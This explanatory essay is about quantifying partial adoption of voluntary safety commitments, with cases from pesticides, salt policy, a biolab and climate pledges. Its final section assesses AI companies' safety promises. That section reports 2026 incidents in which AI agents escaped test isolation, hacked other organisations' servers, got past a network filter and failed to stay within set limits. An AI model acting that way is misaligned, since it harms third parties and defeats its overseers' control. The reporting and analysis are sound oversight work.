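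The Arizona judge's ruling, *CBD v. EPA Order* (2024), describes how some farmers bought dicamba-tolerant seed to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying. This reduces visible damage, but a count of damaged fields would not include what the farmers paid for the seed, and the companies that sell it gain customers because the spray drifts. An assessor who saw damage fall in such an area might wrongly conclude that people had started to follow the label.

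### Salt in English food

In 2011 the British government introduced the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a voluntary agreement with industry on improving people's health. It gave food companies more freedom to set their own salt-reduction targets and monitor their own progress. Ministers were relying on companies to keep cutting salt with less outside pressure, although this assumption was part of a policy rather than a formal risk calculation.

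Salt intake in England kept falling, but more slowly. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, estimated how much disease the slowdown had caused. They used measurements of salt in urine collected over 24 hours, so they didn't have to rely on what people remembered eating.

The researchers first compared the trends before and after 2011, a method called interrupted time series. Between 2003 and 2010, men's average intake had fallen by 0.20 grams a day each year. The researchers assumed that this decline would have continued without the Deal, and treated the gap between that forecast and the measured intake as the Deal's effect. They then used a computer model of the population to estimate how many more people would become ill at the higher intake.

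For example, suppose men's intake had fallen by only 0.10 grams a day each year after 2011. After seven years they would have been eating 0.7 grams a day less than at the start, but 0.7 grams a day more than if the earlier trend had continued. The model counts the disease that results from that extra 0.7 grams.

FoodNavigator's *UK's voluntary salt-reduction programme linked to thousands of heart disease* (2019) gives the study's results as 9,900 additional cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer. The researchers projected 26,000 and 3,800 additional cases, respectively, by 2025 if the policy did not change.

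In comments for journalists published by Britain's Science Media Centre, one critic doubted that salt has much to do with stomach cancer and said that bacterial infection and other causes of stomach inflammation are probably far more important. Even if the critic is right, most of the first estimate would still hold, because stomach cancer accounts for only about 13% of its additional cases.

The critic's other, more damaging point is that progress may have slowed because the remaining cuts were harder to make, since many people dislike unsalted food and salt helps to preserve it. Before 2011, companies may have removed the salt that nobody would miss, leaving cuts that would noticeably change the taste. If so, the old trend would have flattened under any policy, and the study attributes too much of the disease to the Deal. England had no comparison group that kept the earlier arrangements,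 so the trend alone can't rule this out.

Laverty and colleagues concluded that partnerships of this kind are unlikely to produce the best health gains without robust, independent target-setting, monitoring and enforcement. Their data support this only indirectly. Before 2011, companies had also cut salt voluntarily, but the targets were set by the Food Standards Agency, a government body. The study therefore compares two voluntary arrangements and can't show what a legal limit on salt would have achieved. Its findings are consistent with what happened with the nuclear accident guidelines, which many plants neglected while nobody outside was checking.

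### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foreign animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among livestock. The laboratory would replace one on an island off Long Island, New York, so water would no longer surround a pathogen that escaped.

Congress told the department to estimate the risk of an accidental release, not the risk of terrorism or other deliberate acts. It also barred the department from committing money to construction until the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, had reviewed the estimate. The Council found many shortcomings in the department's first assessment, published in 2010. Congress then required a second assessment and review, and again held back the construction money.

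The estimated risk of a release was far lower in the second assessment, published in 2012, than in the first. The drop could mean that the department had designed a safer building, changed its method of calculation, or become more confident in the people who would work there.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) describes the new quantitative framework as an important advance on the 2010 method. The new framework makes the second estimate easier to check, but because the method changed, the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much safer the laboratory had become.

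The reviewers also thought the department was too optimistic about human error. Small changes in this assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pathogen can escape only if a worker skips a decontamination step and a colleague fails to notice. If each mistake happens once in 1,000 times, and the two are unrelated, both happen once in a million times. If each happens once in 100 times, both happen once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often.

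The two mistakes may also be related. Both people could be tired, or the whole shift could be in a hurry. If workers skip one step in 100 and the colleague misses half of the skipped steps, both failures occur together one time in 200. An additional filter that stops nine out of ten escapes would improve the design, but it would make up for only a small part of the difference between one in a million and one in 200.

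A filter also depends on behaviour, because people have to maintain it, but an assessor can inspect and test it before the laboratory opens. The department had no staff in Kansas to observe in 2012, so it had to predict how reliably future workers would follow procedures year after year.

The National Research Council noted that the department had put off work on three critical areas until construction began or the laboratory was closer to opening, so the calculation may have left out some risks entirely. Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012) reports that, overall, the council judged the new assessment a "substantial improvement" that still did not characterise the risks adequately.

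The criticism shows that the department hadn't supported its lower figure well enough for Congress to rely on it. It is not evidence that anyone in Kansas neglected a safety procedure, or that the true risk was as high as the 2010 figure. The possible harm at that stage was a bad decision about whether and how to build.

### Who bore the harm, and when did anyone notice?

The people who made these assumptions were mostly not the ones at risk if they were wrong. Dicamba damaged the crops of farmers who had not sprayed it, and the lizard lost habitat while oil companies avoided the restrictions of a listing. In Kansas, an escaped disease could have spread to the animals of ranchers who had no say in how the laboratory trained its staff. Harm from the salt agreement was spread across the population, and nobody who had a stroke could tell whether the Deal had contributed.

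Dicamba damage came to light sooner than the additional disease from salt. Farmers can see damaged soybeans in the same season, and dicamba injuries appeared in 2017, the first year of use. These early reports were of limited use because EPA discounted them. The agency renewed its approval in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit did not cancel it until 2020. The additional disease from salt was visible only in a statistical comparison, which researchers published eight years after the Deal began.

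The lizard waited longest to be listed. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2012) promised in a statement on its 2012 decision to monitor the voluntary measures closely, and said it could reconsider. It listed the species 12 years later, six years after the Comptroller had stopped running the Texas plan. The delay matters more than it would for a weedkiller, which farmers can stop using next season, because nobody has managed to recreate the lost dunes and natural processes would take centuries or longer to do so.

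In Kansas, reviewers found the weak assumptions before construction because Congress had made funding depend on their report. The Texas plan had no similar check before companies could rely on it. Its safeguard was that the Service could list the lizard later. To do that in time, the Service needed to know what was happening on land whose owners it could not identify.

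## How can partial and uncertain adoption be put into a number?

The Fish and Wildlife Service knew in 2012 that the Texas plan covered 71% of the lizard's mapped habitat. An assessor with a figure like that still has to work out how much risk the plan removes. The assessor can do this in one line with the formula in the first section, but only by assuming that all participants are alike and will keep participating. Dropping those assumptions takes only ordinary arithmetic and can more than double the estimate.

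### A hundred sites

Imagine a hundred industrial sites, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year. A voluntary practice cuts that chance by 90%, to 0.1%. The number of accidents to expect each year is the sum of the chances at all the sites:

- If no site follows the practice, it is 100 × 1%, or 1.0.
- If every site follows it, it is 100 × 0.1%, or 0.1.
- If 80 sites follow it, they contribute 80 × 0.1%, or 0.08. The other 20 contribute 20 × 1%, or 0.20. The total is 0.28, which is about one accident every three and a half years.

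The 20 sites without the practice cause 0.20 of those 0.28 accidents, or about 71%, so improving the practice itself would have a limited effect. If it cut the risk by 99% instead of 90%, the total would fall only to 0.21. Persuading ten more sites to adopt the existing version would lower it slightly further, to 0.19.

The assessor may not know that the adoption rate is 80%. Suppose it is equally likely to be 60% or 100%. The expected number of accidents would be 0.46 at 60% and 0.10 at 100%, which again average 0.28. Because each extra adopter removes the same amount of risk, a best guess at the adoption rate gives the right average even if the assessor is very unsure of it. But a best guess isn't enough if the sites have to stay under a limit. If the limit were 0.3 accidents a year, the estimate of 0.28 would pass, even though there would be an even chance that the true figure was 0.46.

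### If the sites that opt out are the dangerous ones

Sites that skip a safety practice may well be worse in other ways, such as having older equipment or fewer staff. Suppose a non-adopter is inherently three times as risky as an adopter, while the average risk across all hundred sites is still 1%.

If an adopter's inherent risk is r, the expected number of accidents without the practice is 80r + (20 × 3r), or 140r. This has to equal 1.0, so r is about 0.71% and a non-adopter's risk is about 2.14%. The practice then cuts the adopters' risk to 0.071%. The 80 adopters cause about 0.06 accidents a year and the 20 non-adopters cause 0.43, for a total of 0.49.

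The error can also go the other way, if the most dangerous sites are the ones that adopt:

| Inherent risk | Accidents at adopters | Accidents at non-adopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Non-adopters three times as risky | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Adopters three times as risky | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Adoption is 80% of sites in every row, but in the second row the adopters account for only 57% of the inherent risk. Putting 57% into the formula instead of 80% gives 0.49 directly. So the adoption rate an assessor needs is the adopters' share of the risk, and a count of sites is only a rough substitute. The emissions planners' "rule penetration", from the first section, is already a share of this kind.

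An assessor needs evidence to choose a row, because Responsible Care and the forestry programme attracted opposite kinds of firm. When dirty firms join, risk falls only if they then apply the practice. Without evidence about the sites in question, an assessor could report a range of 0.17 to 0.49, although the "three times" figure is itself a guess.

### If the adopters all stop at once

In the earlier example of sites with equal inherent risk, if there is an even chance that every adopter abandons the practice at the same time, the expected number of accidents is 0.64, the average of 0.28 if they continue and 1.0 if they stop. More generally, it is 0.28 plus 0.72 times the chance that they all stop. Even a 10% chance adds 0.07, about a quarter of the original estimate. If non-adopters are instead inherently three times as risky as adopters, an even chance that all adopters stop raises the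 estimate from 0.49 to 0.74.

The average would still be 0.64 if each adopter decided separately, with the same even chance of stopping, because about 40 sites would carry on and 40 × 0.1% + 60 × 1% is 0.64. But the range of outcomes would be narrower. Between 31 and 49 adopters would usually remain, so the expected number of accidents would be between about 0.56 and 0.72. If the adopters all continue or all stop together, it is either 0.28 or 1.0. The chance of three or more accidents in one year, which might overwhelm the local emergency services, is about 2.7% if the sites decide separately and 4.1% if they decide together.

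Sites are likely to stop together if they follow the practice for the same reason. If 80 managers have each decided that a practice is worthwhile, a few may change their minds in any year. If all 80 follow it to get a discount from the same insurer, most could stop within months if the discount ended. The Texas lizard plan had this weakness because every participant depended on one administrator, the Comptroller, who gave it up in 2018.

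A good record is also weaker evidence against all the sites stopping together than it looks. Ten years of records from 80 sites cover 800 site-years, so if they show few lapses, the assessor can be fairly confident that individual lapses are rare. But they cover only ten years in which a joint collapse could have happened. Even if the chance of a collapse were 10% each year, there would be a 35% chance of seeing none in ten years.

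### Gradual decline

Adoption can also wear away slowly. Suppose that 80 sites start with the practice and one adopter in ten gives it up each year:

| Year | Sites still following the practice | Expected accidents that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.72 |

Over the ten years, this adds up to 5.3 accidents, compared with 2.8 if adoption had stayed at 80%. An assessor who measured adoption in the first year and used it for a ten-year permit would fail to predict almost half the accidents.

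Regular checks can prevent much of this. If inspectors visited every three years, as the NRC's did for its required guidelines, and got the lapsed sites to start again, adoption would average about 72%. The sites would have about 0.35 accidents a year instead of the 0.53 they average over ten years without inspections.

The rate of decline is hard to find. In 2011 the NRC's inspectors could count the plants that included the voluntary guidelines in drills, but one count doesn't show whether the number was falling, or how fast. An assessor needs at least two measurements, made the same way some years apart.

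Participants can also stay in a programme but do the work badly. If all 80 sites keep the practice but it now cuts their risk by only 60%, the estimate rises from 0.28 to 0.52. That is nearly as large an increase as if 28 of the sites had dropped the practice, and an assessor who only counted participants would miss it.

### The average and the worst-protected

In the simple example, 80% adoption gives an average accident risk of 0.28% a year, but no site has that risk. The risk is 0.1% at a site with the practice and 1% at a site without it. For somebody who lives beside a site for 30 years, the average implies an 8% chance of at least one accident, but the chance is 3% beside an adopter and 26% beside a non-adopter. If the non-adopters are also the inherently riskier sites, the chance beside one of them rises to 48%.

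A regional hospital can plan with the average risk because it treats casualties from every site. A regulator deciding whether anyone faces an unacceptable risk needs to know the risk to people without protection, and EPA's aim of considering "all workers" implies using that figure too. If adoption rises from 80% to 95%, the average risk falls by about half, but people who live near the five remaining non-adopters face the same risk as before.

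Giving both the expected number of accidents and the chance of one at each unprotected site avoids most of the confusion. Both fit in one line, such as "0.28 accidents a year, with a 1% chance at each of the 20 unprotected sites", and readers can see who is still at risk.

### When one failure is enough

Two accidents at the industrial sites are roughly twice as bad as one, but other harms don't add up this way. If foot-and-mouth disease escapes from one laboratory and spreads through a country's livestock, a second escape makes the outcome only a little worse. For harms like this, an assessor needs to estimate the probability of at least one failure.

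Suppose five operators each have a 2% chance of such a failure in a year, and a practice again cuts that risk by 90%, to 0.2%. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that nobody fails is the product of each operator's chance of avoiding failure. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure.

| Who follows the practice | Calculation for one year | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
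| Nobody | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% | 64% |
| Four of the five | 1 − (0.998⁴ × 0.98) | 2.8% | 25% |
| All five | 1 − 0.998⁵ | 1.0% | 9.5% |

One operator that opts out nearly triples the risk. The proportional increase is almost the same as for the hundred sites at 80% adoption, because when the individual chances of failure are small, the chance of at least one failure is close to their sum. The other operators can do little about it. Even if the four adopters became perfectly safe, the chance of disaster would still be 2%, the fifth operator's own risk. If the operator that opts out were also inherently three times as risky as each of the adopters, with the average inherent risk still at 2%, the total would be 4.8%.

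The adoption rate can rise while the danger grows. Suppose the five operators become twelve, and eleven of them follow the practice. Adoption rises from 80% to 92%, but the yearly chance of at least one failure also rises, from 2.8% to 4.1%, because more operators could fail.

The calculation overstates the risk if operators tend to fail at the same time. In the extreme case, five operators without the practice all rely on the same part, and only that part can fail. The chance of any failure is then 2%, because either all five fail together or none do. The 9.6% figure applies only if their failures have separate causes.

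### Promises about the climate

People who forecast global warming have to decide how much weight to give governments' promises. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries make pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), to limit their emissions over roughly the next decade. Many countries have also set a date for reaching net zero, when they would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The agreement has no penalty for missing a target.

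The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) doesn't pick one adoption rate for these promises. It publishes separate scenarios in its yearly *Emissions Gap Report*. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the results from the latest edition, which UNEP published on 21 October 2026:

| What countries do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue their current policies | 2.8°C |
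| Meet their NDCs and continue similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Meet their NDCs and additional net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

These are conditional forecasts. Each holds only if a stated assumption is true, and even then only with some probability. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026) quotes UNEP as saying that if countries deliver their national climate pledges (NDCs) and continue similar efforts, there is a 66% chance of limiting warming to 2.6°C. That leaves about a one-in-three chance of more warming even if every country did so.

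Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, reached similar figures in November. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Adding countries' submitted and binding long-term targets lowers the projection to 2.1°C, and adding all announced targets lowers it to 1.9°C. If a country's target would allow more emissions than its existing policies are likely to produce, the analysts sensibly use the policies instead, since crediting the target could make the forecast worse.

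Some questions can be answered without judging whether governments will keep their promises. One is whether current pledges are enough for UNEP's most ambitious scenario, which would limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C before temperatures fall again. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), that scenario would require emissions cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Current pledges, even if fully delivered, would cut emissions by only 5–8% and 11–15%. The pledges fall short whether they get full credit or none, so, as in the NRC's procedure, those two calculations are enough to answer the question. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall has a harder decision, because 2.1°C of warming might call for a different wall than 2.8°C.

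### Why the gap narrowed

The gap between the pledge scenario and the current-policy scenario was smaller in the 2026 report than before, largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement, according to Mail & Guardian. UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with projections from current American policies, so the smaller gap is not mainly a sign of governments catching up with their promises.

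The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that projected warming under current policies was the same as the year before, while projected warming under pledges rose by about 0.2°F (0.1°C). The gap between the two therefore narrowed only because the projection for pledges got worse. UNEP attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions.

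Another gap looks smaller because UNEP changed what it measures against. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, puts emissions in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes above the most ambitious path if countries deliver all their NDCs, including conditional ones. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the 1.5°C path in the previous year's report. That path assumed cuts had begun in 2020, which they had not, so UNEP replaced it with one that starts in 2025 and allows more warming before temperatures fall.

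The American withdrawal also shows why a count of participants can mislead. Around two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges, but those that arrived after the 2025 report made a negligible difference to the projections, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026). The departure of one large emitter mattered more. As with the hundred sites, the useful adoption rate is the share of total risk, here emissions, that participants account for.

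The baseline of current policies can also change. Common Dreams quotes UNEP's finding that the US had repealed most of the climate policies in the Inflation Reduction Act and rolled back several long-standing regulations. Projected American emissions for 2030 are now almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than they were under the previous administration's policies. Judging by the new projection, a forecast that gave full credit to American laws and none to American promises would still have been too low. Some of the rollbacks are being challenged in court, so the figure could change again.

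Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. UNEP says in its summary that solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasters expected, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted ten years ago. A country could meet its pledge just because solar panels became cheap. A forecaster should count the lower emissions, but meeting the pledge this way would be poor evidence that the government will keep a harder one.

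### Grading the promises

UNEP's scenarios include every promise of a given type or none of them. *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, 2023) instead rated countries' net-zero targets by how believable they were, based on whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether existing policies would put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. The European Union's target did well on all three and received a "higher confidence" rating. About 90% of the targets assessed were rated "lower" or "much lower".

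Rogelj and colleagues then added the targets to their forecast one grade at a time:

| Case | What the forecast includes | Median warming |
|---|---|---|
| A | Current policies only | 2.6°C in 2100 |
| B | Current policies and higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C in 2100 |
| C | Case B and lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C in 2100 |
| D | Case C and much-lower-confidence targets | 1.9°C in 2100 |
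| E | All NDCs and all net-zero targets | 1.7°C at the century's peak |

(These are medians, so warming is as likely to be above each figure as below it. UNEP's figures have a 66% chance of holding, and they also use newer data, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.)

Warming is 0.7°C lower in case D than in case A. The most credible targets account for only 0.2°C of the difference, and the lower-confidence targets, the middle grade, account for 0.4°C. A forecaster with time to investigate some of the promises should probably start with the middle grade, because the findings there would change the forecast most.

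This method often uses the evidence better than counting all promises equally, but the grades aren't probabilities. Each case either includes a target at full strength or leaves it out, so no case covers a country that only half meets its target. A "higher confidence" rating could mean that such targets are met 60% of the time or 95%.

The criteria partly overlap with the NRC's characteristics, which also favour written commitments and detailed plans. Rogelj and colleagues argue that putting a target into law helps it survive a change of government, though they accept that neither a law nor a plan guarantees success. Their remaining criterion is whether existing policies are already reducing emissions. This is harder to meet with documents alone, but the American reversal shows that an assessment based on current policies can quickly go out of date.

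Even case A, which gives no credit for promises, depends heavily on an assumption about how governments will continue their current policies after 2030. Under different versions of that assumption, Rogelj and colleagues put yearly emissions in 2100 between about zero and 90 billion tonnes, and warming in case A between 1.7°C and 3.0°C. That 1.3°C range is nearly twice the difference between the medians for cases A and D. In case E, where governments keep all their promises, the range is only 1.6°C to 2.1°C, because the promises specify much of what happens later in the century.

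The climate's response to a given amount of emissions is also uncertain. In case B, the median warming is 2.4°C, but there is a one-in-three chance of reaching 2.6°C and a one-in-ten chance of reaching 3.2°C. Someone planning for a bad outcome could therefore judge every government's promises correctly and still be badly wrong about the warming.

### What does a single weighted figure hide?

Rogelj and colleagues didn't combine their cases into one number. A forecaster could do so by giving each case a probability. Suppose one analyst gives case B a 75% chance and case C a 25% chance, while another thinks cases A and C are equally likely. Using the median for each case, both get an average of 2.3°C.

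A town whose flood defences can cope with up to 2.5°C of warming would reach different conclusions depending on which analyst it followed. If we ignore uncertainty about the climate's response, the first analyst's view implies that the defences will hold in both cases, while the second's implies an even chance that they fail. The figure of 0.64 accidents a year has the same drawback, because it is an average and the sites in that example will have a rate of either 0.28 or 1.0.

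Some decisions need a single figure, though. Suppose preventing an accident at the hundred sites is worth $10 million, and a rule that would make every site follow the practice costs $5 million a year. If the 80 adopters are sure to continue, the rule cuts accidents from 0.28 to 0.1 a year. That is worth $1.8 million, so the rule isn't worthwhile. If there is an even chance of collapse, the rule cuts accidents from 0.64 to 0.1 a year, which is worth $5.4 million and justifies the cost. The rule becomes worthwhile when the chance of collapse is above about 44%. Nobody is likely to know that chance precisely, but people with different estimates can check whether they fall on the same side of 44% and so lead to the same decision.

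When scenarios have no probabilities, people can choose the one they like. A minister can quote 2.1°C and a campaigner 2.8°C, and both will be citing UNEP accurately. Rogelj and colleagues complained that forecasts based on policies and those based on promises had together created "a climate of confusion". Their grades help by showing that the cooler cases depend on weaker promises.

Separate scenarios are also easier to correct. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, UNEP could replace the American pledge with its actual policies and recalculate. Someone with only a blended figure of 2.3°C couldn't have told how much of it depended on the United States.

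## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Rogelj and colleagues graded net-zero targets partly on whether governments' policies were already cutting emissions. An assessor grading AI companies' safety promises needs similar evidence of what the companies have done. Their record is uneven. Companies have published a good deal about what their models can do and very little about how they protect those models from theft. Anthropic has withdrawn its best-known promise, and OpenAI has given outside evaluators less access than its chief executive pledged. Both companies also halted training or held back models in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong.

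### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

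Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

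| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Nine others | 36.7% to 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The companies' average score was 53.3%, but an assessor of the most severe risks should give more weight to the highest scorers. The top six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, and averaged 74.4%. Several of the others, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mostly don't build the most capable models, so their low scores are weaker evidence of the overall danger.

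Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits their other numbers. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34.4%), and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government.

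The best result was 92.2%, for labelling AI-generated images and sound. This figure is inflated because companies that don't make models for generating images or sound got the points automatically. The eight that do averaged 83.9%.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose how, since the details could help a thief, would score zero. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

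The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. The 33/50 pollution programme raised the same problem. So 53% can't be used as the adoption rate in the first section's formula.

Some of the promises would also be hard to break. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so on a strict reading it required nothing of a company slightly behind the leaders. Wang and colleagues still scored each company's main model, and they recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

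### Safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

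Publishing a safety framework was the easiest part of the promise to check, and 40% of signatories had not done it. The 12 published frameworks were also weak by the standards of other industries. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical fields, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies didn't quantify how much risk they would accept or say which capabilities would make them stop development. Without such limits, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise not to exceed them.

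Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed similar commitments in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but hasn't published the results. A study that relied on public documents would not count these tests, even though they may well have happened.

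### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised that if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would pause development until the safeguards caught up. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy instead relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

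Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may not make anyone safer, because rivals with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace. This is partly right. In the earlier example of five operators, shutting one down would lower the yearly chance of at least one disastrous failure only from 9.6% to 7.8%. But the shutdown removes that operator's share of the risk, so the total would fall unless the others became more dangerous as a result. Anthropic thinks they might, but nobody has good evidence on how much more dangerous they would become.

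The main objection is that the promise no longer applies when people would most need it. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when none of them has a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. In the company's defence, it announced the change openly instead of keeping a promise on paper that it expected to break. An assessor who had given the old promise full credit would still have had to revise their risk estimate.

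Before Anthropic made its safeguards depend on its rivals, OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework contains a milder warning that its measures may protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

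Clauses like these make the companies' promises depend on one another. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one company's neglect could weaken safeguards at several companies at once, just as the 80 adopters in the previous section might all stop together.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company's AI agent escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then held back some of their work.

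| When (2026) | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | The break-ins at three organisations |
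| September | OpenAI paused most training and testing of its most capable models, and most of their use with software tools | An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given |

(Some news reports linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, not to the chatbot incident.)

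The companies withheld the two releases before anyone had reported harm from the models. In each case the company measured a danger and gave up sales, which is good evidence that internal tests can change a company's decisions. The three pauses all followed incidents in which models had already got past their developers' controls, and two followed attacks on other organisations.

Both companies' break-ins happened while the models were being tested, so delaying a product launch would not have protected the victims. Pausing training or testing would have, but neither company paused until after the attacks.

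The pauses also show that companies will sometimes accept delays that no regulator has required, but not how long that willingness will last. Two weeks is a short interruption in a process that takes months, and OpenAI itself decides when it has enough additional safeguards to restart the work it paused in September.

Anthropic, at least, hasn't slowed its development overall. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that two months later METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei hadn't promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, though the acceleration looks hypocritical. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, responded by promising a report on the company's pace and on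 how well it is following its own policy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei did make one promise that didn't depend on rivals. In his essay of 12 September, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he said Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

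Anthropic acted within five weeks, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to tools and systems broadly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval. The company can remove only certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

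OpenAI took nine weeks and offered less. On 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

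These assessors' access includes source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

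The publishing terms are also stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

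Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly kept a later, weaker promise to the White House but not Altman's pledge. This seems fair. With a yes-or-no indicator, Wang and colleagues might well have given OpenAI the point, since outside assessors do work inside the company. By the standard of "employee-like access", however, OpenAI has only partly kept the pledge. The adoption rate depends on what counts as adoption, as it did with the nuclear accident guidelines.

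### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges argues that even Anthropic's arrangement is no real check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit.

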